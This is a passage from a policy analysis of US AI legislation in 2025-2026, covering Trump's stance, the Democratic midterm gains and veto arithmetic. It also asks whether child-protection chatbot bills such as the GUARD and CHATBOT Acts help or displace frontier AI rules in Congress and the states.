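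Kupor told Curi that a fixed set of rules could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. He and other officials preferred outside audits and direct reports to company boards. They thought these could be as effective as government oversight because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. That law gives a company a strong reason to report test results accurately, but it does not stop the company from releasing a model that it has accurately described as dangerous. Biden's reporting rule did not prevent this either.

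The government was already doing more than Trump's September posts suggested. Curi reported that the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under the June order. The department did so even though its head, Lutnick, wanted Washington to stay out of the way.

Wiles has since left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that she had been the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. With her departure, the officials who wanted oversight lost the person best placed to get Trump's agreement.

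### A change of tone or of position

Trump sounded more open to AI safeguards in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later he discussed AI with Xi Jinping, China's president, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The talks suggest that Trump did not consider loss of control a hoax.

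On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

Trump's position on what AI companies should have to do has changed only once, in June, though his tone has ranged from hoax posts to talk of guardrails. In May he refused to sign even a voluntary testing scheme. In June he signed a weaker one, and by October three leading companies had taken part. In September he rejected the industry-funded regulator and hosted executives who signed a commitment that was only "morally binding". Nothing he said in November went further.

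Trump has hesitantly accepted compulsory rules aimed at China. On 16 November the White House ordered the Commerce Department to close a loophole that allegedly let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. Hours later Trump said he understood "both sides" and would make a decision, according to Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*. Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's Commerce Department for not being tougher, so the two were opponents on chips as well as on oversight.

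Trump's change of tone could still affect other Republicans. By November, Republicans who wanted guardrails could quote the president, whom they would have had to contradict in September. But his remarks commit him to so little that opponents of regulation can quote him too. Republicans can take a cue from the president only if his message is clear, and he sent at least three different messages on AI in ten weeks.

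### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Associated Press, *Democrats win House, take control of Congress*, 2026) and will control them from 3 January 2027. They will have at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). They gained Tillis's Senate seat in North Carolina.

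Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table shows how many Republican votes an AI bill would need to reach that threshold, and to meet the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement, if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats from January 2027 | About 255 | At least 54 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 for most bills |
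| Republicans needed to pass it | None | Up to 6 |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed to override | About 35 of 180 | Up to 13 of 46 |

Democrats could probably get a moderate bill to Trump's desk, but they would struggle to override his veto. If everyone on the list of nine voted for it, along with the other Republicans Raw Story named as disagreeing with Trump, leaving out Tillis, Democrats would gain at most eight House Republicans and six Republican senators. Six would be just enough to pass the bill in the Senate, but an override would take about twice as many Republicans there and more than four times as many in the House.

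Republicans sometimes override Trump. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because Congress had not used it to repeal Section 230, and large majorities of Republicans in both chambers voted to pass it again. That was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term. An AI measure would have its best chance inside a similar bill, where supporters of chip controls put their proposals.

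The election also changed who decides what Congress votes on. The small group of Republicans behind frontier AI bills got its influence largely from rank. In January, Thune will stop being majority leader and Cruz will stop chairing the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, who wants stricter rules than Cruz does, is in line to replace him. Hawley will no longer chair the subcommittee where he held his hearing.

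Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. Sam Altman could decline Hawley's invitation in September, but he couldn't easily ignore a subpoena. In *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, CBS News expected a clash with the administration over legislation and oversight.

Republicans who thought Trump was wrong in September will have to decide in 2027 whether to vote for bills that come mostly from Democrats. Mike Rounds opposed Biden's order in 2023 even though he was working with Democrats on AI. Democrats could make those votes easier by giving Hawley or Maloy a leading part in a bill. But Democrats might also prefer a strong bill that Trump vetoes to a weak one that he signs, because they could campaign on the veto in 2028.

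## Whether child-protection chatbot bills help or displace frontier AI rules

Republicans in Congress have voted with Democrats for chatbot bills, which restrict conversational AI products to protect minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved one on 30 April 2026, and the House passed another two months later. No frontier bill has reached the floor of either chamber. The chatbot bills may get both parties used to regulating AI, which would help people who want rules against catastrophic risk. But they may also displace frontier bills by using up the time, attention or bargaining power those bills need.

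### Why Republicans took up child protection

Parents began the campaign in court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families.

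In August 2025 Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Meta, after reports that its internal rules had let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. On 16 September he gave the parents a national audience when Garcia and Raine's father testified before the Judiciary subcommittee he chairs.

These parents had no product to protect from competitors, so it was hard to accuse them of the motives that David Sacks saw in AI companies. Because they were describing deaths that had already happened, a senator could believe them without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

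Protecting children also fit positions that Republicans already held. They had long supported parental control and age checks for pornography, and Vance had made an exception for protecting children online in his Paris speech. The argument about China is weak here, because keeping a 15-year-old off a companion app doesn't delay the next frontier model. In YouGov's survey, concern about technology's effect on children was almost twice as common as concern about human extinction. Mitchell (2026) said in the conservative Daily Signal article *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that a children's safety law would let Republicans "defend their claim of the pro-family party".

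### What the GUARD Act bans, requires and punishes

Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal and three other senators. Parents of harmed children attended the announcement, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). By June 2026 the bill had nineteen co-sponsors from both parties.

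The central measure of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) is a ban on "AI companions" for anyone under 18. The text Hawley offered in committee defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction and also does at least one of two things: it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The bill does not cover a bank's help tool that can discuss only banking, but it might well cover a general assistant that a lonely teenager confides in.

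The ban would work as follows:

1. The law takes effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies freeze every existing companion account.
2. To get an account back, a user proves that they are an adult, for instance with government identification or with age information from a bank or app store. Typing in a birth date is not enough.
3. The company repeats the check periodically and shuts out anyone it finds to be a minor.

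Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system. It would also have to state regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill makes it a crime for a company to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. Offering a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors into suicide, self-harm or violence is a separate crime. Each offence carries a fine of up to $250,000, as does each breach of the age and disclosure rules. (K-12 Dive reported $100,000, the figure in the bill as introduced.) If a court counted every wrongly admitted child as a separate breach, 1,000 children could cost a company $250 million.

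The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that the bill would take the decision away from parents and restrict free speech. It argued in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that some companions can help minors as tutors or coaches. The Miami Herald reported that Ted Cruz voted for Hawley's bill, although he preferred to leave the choice to parents and had introduced his own chatbot bill.

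### The other federal bills

Cruz wrote the CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. It would make AI companies offer family accounts that let parents supervise a child's use. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and companies would have to direct suicidal users to crisis services. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026, along with a privacy bill and a study of AI toys, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026).

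The House had earlier passed its KIDS Act, which mostly concerns social media and gaming platforms but also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to offer parental controls. According to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, an earlier version included mandatory breaks after three hours of continuous use. Republican leaders brought the bill up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and it received 267 of 384 votes, 11 more than it needed.

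| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions on AI | Furthest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, H.R. 7757 | Brett Guthrie (R) | Disclosure and parental controls | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
| GUARD Act, S. 3062 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban on companions for minors; age checks | Cleared committee, 30 April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act, S. 4407 | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Family accounts; parental consent | Cleared committee, 5 August 2026 |
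| Youth AI Privacy Act, S. 4199 | Ed Markey (D) | No advertising to minors; limits on chatbots' memory of them | Cleared committee, 5 August 2026 |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act, S. 5171 | Tammy Duckworth (D), Lisa Murkowski (R) | Study and action plan on AI toys | Cleared committee, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855 | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) | Safety, privacy and parental control rules | Introduced, June 2026 |
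| Kim–Husted bill | Andy Kim (D), Jon Husted (R) | No romantic talk with minors or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced, July 2026 |

By early December 2026 Congress had apparently sent none of these bills to Trump. The KIDS Act, including its chatbot provisions, is stuck mainly because of an older dispute over social media. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that Marsha Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell wanted a stronger bill, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). KOSA would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children. The House left that duty out of its bill.

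Congress has passed one related law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which Cruz sponsored in the Senate. It criminalises publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In August 2026 it was the only enacted measure in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe.

### Chatbot laws in the states

States have done much more. By August, governors in 15 states had signed 16 chatbot laws, according to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Eight of the laws had a Democratic lead sponsor, four had a Republican one, and the rest came from committees or a state budget. Six of the 15 states had Republican governors: Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Utah. By November, legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026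 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

Some of these laws are stricter than anything Congress is considering. New Hampshire's, sponsored by a Republican, lets individuals sue a provider whose chatbot knowingly encourages a child to self-harm or take drugs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Others only require a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

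### How chatbot bills could help

Child-protection chatbot bills bring together groups that would need each other to pass a frontier AI law. The CHATBOT Act's supporters include the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, and the American Federation of Teachers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also backs it. That group has spent years lobbying for tests of frontier models, and a chatbot bill gives it a reason to meet with Republican offices about something they are likely to welcome.

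A chatbot law that survived a court challenge would also establish that the government may regulate what an AI company sells. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described the CHATBOT Act as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge. A ruling that upheld chatbot disclosures might help defend a duty to publish safety plans. It would matter less for a requirement to test whether a model can design a pathogen, because such testing doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

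Chatbot laws also create duties that resemble those in frontier bills. Gluck and Fryc record whether each chatbot law requires risk assessments, independent audits, or testing before or after release. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Regulators who learn to read these reports could later review reports about cyber attacks, though they would need quite different experts.

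Lawmakers seem to have reused some legal ideas from child-protection bills. Hawley's GUARD Act punishes companies that recklessly ignore what a chatbot does to children, and in September 2026 he proposed liability for companies that recklessly design AI agents. KOSA includes a duty of care, as does the frontier bill that John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the frontier bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks.

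A third borrowing is the idea that federal law should leave states free to pass stricter rules. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the KIDS Act in June as "a floor, not the ceiling", and Sara Jacobs used almost the same words for the SAFE AI Act in November. All three ideas are much older than AI, so the lawmakers could have found them without any chatbot bill. But Hawley's case is fairly convincing, because he applied the same test to chatbots and frontier AI within a year.

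### How they could displace frontier rules

The simplest objection to chatbot bills is that they do nothing about catastrophic risk. The GUARD Act covers chatbots that companies offer to the public, but many of the dangers that frontier bills address arise from models that companies test or use internally. A public chatbot could also meet all of the Act's requirements and still help an adult plan a cyberattack.

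Hawley's bill also lets the Attorney General write regulations, but not ones that address the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond what the bill covers. Extending its duties to catastrophic risk would therefore require another law, which frontier advocates are already asking Congress to pass.

A weak law can also reduce pressure for a strong one. Cantwell complained that the House was trying to get "bad legislation with a good title" passed, so that people would "think somebody's done something", according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). She was talking about children's safety, but a lawmaker who has voted for an "AI safety" bill about chatbots could also tell voters worried about rogue agents that something has been done. Companies can weaken a bill further. McQue reported that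 technology companies, including Google, were helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of their main products.

The effect on legislative time is harder to assess. The KIDS Act took little floor time, since the House's fast procedure allows only 40 minutes of debate. Committee time is scarcer, because members and staff have to negotiate every definition, and Cruz's committee handles both child-protection and frontier AI bills.

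### The bargain that failed in 2025

Lawmakers could also agree to displace state laws on frontier AI in return for protecting children. They nearly did so in mid-2025.

In May 2025, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz limited the ban to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. His Commerce Committee said in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that states could still enforce "tech-neutral" laws, including those on child online safety. A tech-neutral law treats all products alike, so this assurance did not clearly cover laws written specifically for chatbots.

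At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on artists' control over their voices and likenesses. But even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any strict chatbot law.

The agreement contained no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. New York's legislature had just passed a frontier AI bill and California's was considering SB 53, so both states could have been unable to enforce such laws if they took the money.

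Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She turned to Cantwell, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Supporters of chatbot bills can fairly claim the defeat of the ban on state AI laws as a victory for frontier rules too. California and New York enacted their frontier laws later that year, and concern for children was a major reason the ban did not block them. But Blackburn never objected to blocking frontier laws, and she might have accepted the ban if it had included a better exemption for children. She also said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed something like KOSA and an online privacy law.

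The quarrel also delayed children's legislation. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) reported a "messy fallout" between the two senators, and Cruz's committee did not approve KOSA until August 2026.

### The exemption in Trump's order and the talks of 2026

Trump made a similar distinction in his order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI rules, but not to propose displacing otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own purchases of AI. He made no such exception for frontier AI laws.

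The exemption limited only what Trump's advisers could recommend to Congress. It did not appear in the part of the order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Still, it gave Republican state legislators a good reason to choose chatbot bills over frontier bills, since they could say the president had approved the subject and could expect a fight with the White House over a frontier bill.

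The pattern since then fits that incentive. The four Republican-run states that enacted chatbot laws in 2026 (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have no frontier AI law, and the White House had pressured Nebraska's legislators over AI bills that April. But New Hampshire and Utah passed their chatbot laws before Trump's order, so Republican interest in the subject predates it.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to turn a legislative framework into law by the end of the year. It covered children's safety, copyright and preemption, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). At about the same time, Blackburn published a 291-page draft AI bill of her own.

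By June Blackburn was negotiating the trade she had described a year earlier. Axios reported that the White House would support KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people, in return for a block on some state AI laws. The block would last three years, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Neither account mentions the programme for evaluating advanced AI from Blackburn's draft. Axios also concluded that the frontier bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was no longer the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. This is the best evidence of displacement, because a children's package had replaced a frontier bill in the main negotiations.

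The package's effect on state frontier laws is less clear. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that it would displace "all laws regulating AI or child safety". The James Madison Institute reported that her office called it "subject-matter" preemption, which normally means that a federal law displaces state laws only on the subjects it covers. If the package covered only children and digital copies, SB 53 might have survived. But the technology industry would then have got little of what it wanted, so somebody in the talks probably expected broader preemption.

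The trade faced several obstacles. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that children's groups were uncomfortable with preemption and that White House officials disagreed about how far it should go. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thought KOSA threatened free speech, so it wanted the administration to refuse the trade. The House then passed the KIDS Act without displacing state AI laws.

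Cruz still hoped for a deal. The insurance trade group NAMIC (2026) reported that he said on 21 July he intended to bring up Blackburn's bill if it contained narrow preemption. His committee approved KOSA two weeks later, and he did not mention preemption of state AI laws in his prepared remarks. Congress had twice come close to the bargain without completing it.

### Progress in Congress

Chatbot bills have advanced further in Congress than frontier bills. Five of the seven chatbot bills in the table cleared a committee, and one of those passed the House. Only one of the main frontier bills seems to have cleared a committee by September. One of the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that fits Obernolte's FRONTIER Act.

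That gap alone doesn't show that chatbot bills displaced frontier rules. Chatbot bills would probably have moved faster even if nobody had proposed a frontier bill, because they are cheaper for companies and easier to explain. The GUARD Act went through the Judiciary Committee, so it didn't take up time in Cruz's Commerce Committee.

The two kinds of bill competed in the Commerce Committee that summer. Cruz had scheduled a session on frontier AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety, Stan reported. Legis1, a legislative news service, called this a deliberate strategy to put children's safety ahead of broader AI rules.

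But Cruz may have been tactful in explaining the delay. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown* attributed it to continuing negotiations over mandatory testing and government oversight. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, summarising Punchbowl News, said the three senators were close to a deal when Anthropic's objections put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly, and it did not want the Commerce Department to have a continuing power to seek injunctions.

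Later events also count against displacement. If children's bills had been the main obstacle, the frontier bill should have moved once the committee finished with them on 5 August. But by mid-September the senators still had not published a text and were arguing about who should run the safety tests. Children's bills may have delayed the frontier bill by a few weeks, but disagreement over its contents delayed it more.

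### Whether the same lawmakers sponsor both

At least seven senators have worked on both kinds of bill:

- Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the GUARD Act and a compulsory testing bill.
- Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsored the GUARD Act and proposed testing frontier models before release, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.
- Maggie Hassan co-sponsored the GUARD Act and Mitt Romney's licensing bill.
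- Schiff co-sponsored the CHATBOT Act and wrote one of the three frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues took seriously in December.
- Cruz wrote the CHATBOT Act and joined the frontier talks.
- Blackburn leads on KOSA and included frontier evaluations in her draft.

This overlap would be surprising if lawmakers treated chatbots and frontier AI as alternatives, but it doesn't show that work on chatbots leads to work on frontier AI. Hawley, Blumenthal and Hassan worked on frontier AI first. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced models in 2023 and introduced their testing bill a month before the GUARD Act, and Hassan backed Romney's bill in 2024. Cruz, Warner and Schiff fit that theory better, though the hacking by AI agents in 2026 could explain their interest in frontier AI just as well.

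The overlap is also thinner among Republicans. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, lists twelve senators behind the GUARD Act, seven Democrats and five Republicans. At least three of the Democrats have also sponsored a frontier bill. Of the Republicans, only Hawley is among the nine who worked on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026. A year later, the other four, Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee, had not joined any of the main frontier efforts. If chatbot bills get senators used to regulating AI, the effect has been slow to appear among the Republicans whose votes a frontier law would need.

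### States that passed one, both or neither

Comparing the fifty state legislatures gives a rough test of whether chatbot bills displace frontier AI rules. Based on Gluck and Fryc's August list and the three state frontier laws, the states divide as follows.

| | Frontier law | No frontier law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot law | 2 (California, New York) | 13 | 15 |
| No chatbot law on the list | 1 (Illinois) | 34 | 35 |

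Among states with a chatbot law, 13% also have a frontier law, compared with 3% of other states. If chatbot laws displaced frontier laws, the first share should be the lower one. The order of events doesn't suggest displacement either. New York put its first chatbot rules into its budget in May 2025 and enacted its frontier law that December. California enacted its frontier law in September 2025 and its chatbot law two weeks later.

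Three frontier laws are too few to prove that chatbot laws help. If three of the fifty states had adopted frontier laws at random, there would still be about a 21% chance that at least two of them were among the 15 with chatbot laws. Illinois could also change the result by passing one chatbot bill.

California and New York also differ from most states in ways that affect both laws. Democrats run them, technology companies are a large part of their economies, and their legislatures work for much of the year. A full-time legislature has time for two AI bills, but one that meets for a few months might have to choose between them, as Congress does in an election year. If a sponsor in Georgia or Idaho dropped a frontier bill because a chatbot bill was easier, the table would not show it.

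Broader evidence from the states also suggests that chatbot bills are not displacing frontier rules. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* found that in 2026 legislators were introducing more AI bills than ever, most clearly on chatbots, and were also paying closer attention to frontier models. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and Illinois, the third state to enact a frontier law, is run by Democrats like the first two.

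These counts can't show what Congress would have done without the chatbot bills. A fairer comparison may be possible in 2027, when both kinds of bill must be reintroduced. Cantwell is in line to chair Cruz's committee, and as chair she would decide which subject it takes up first.
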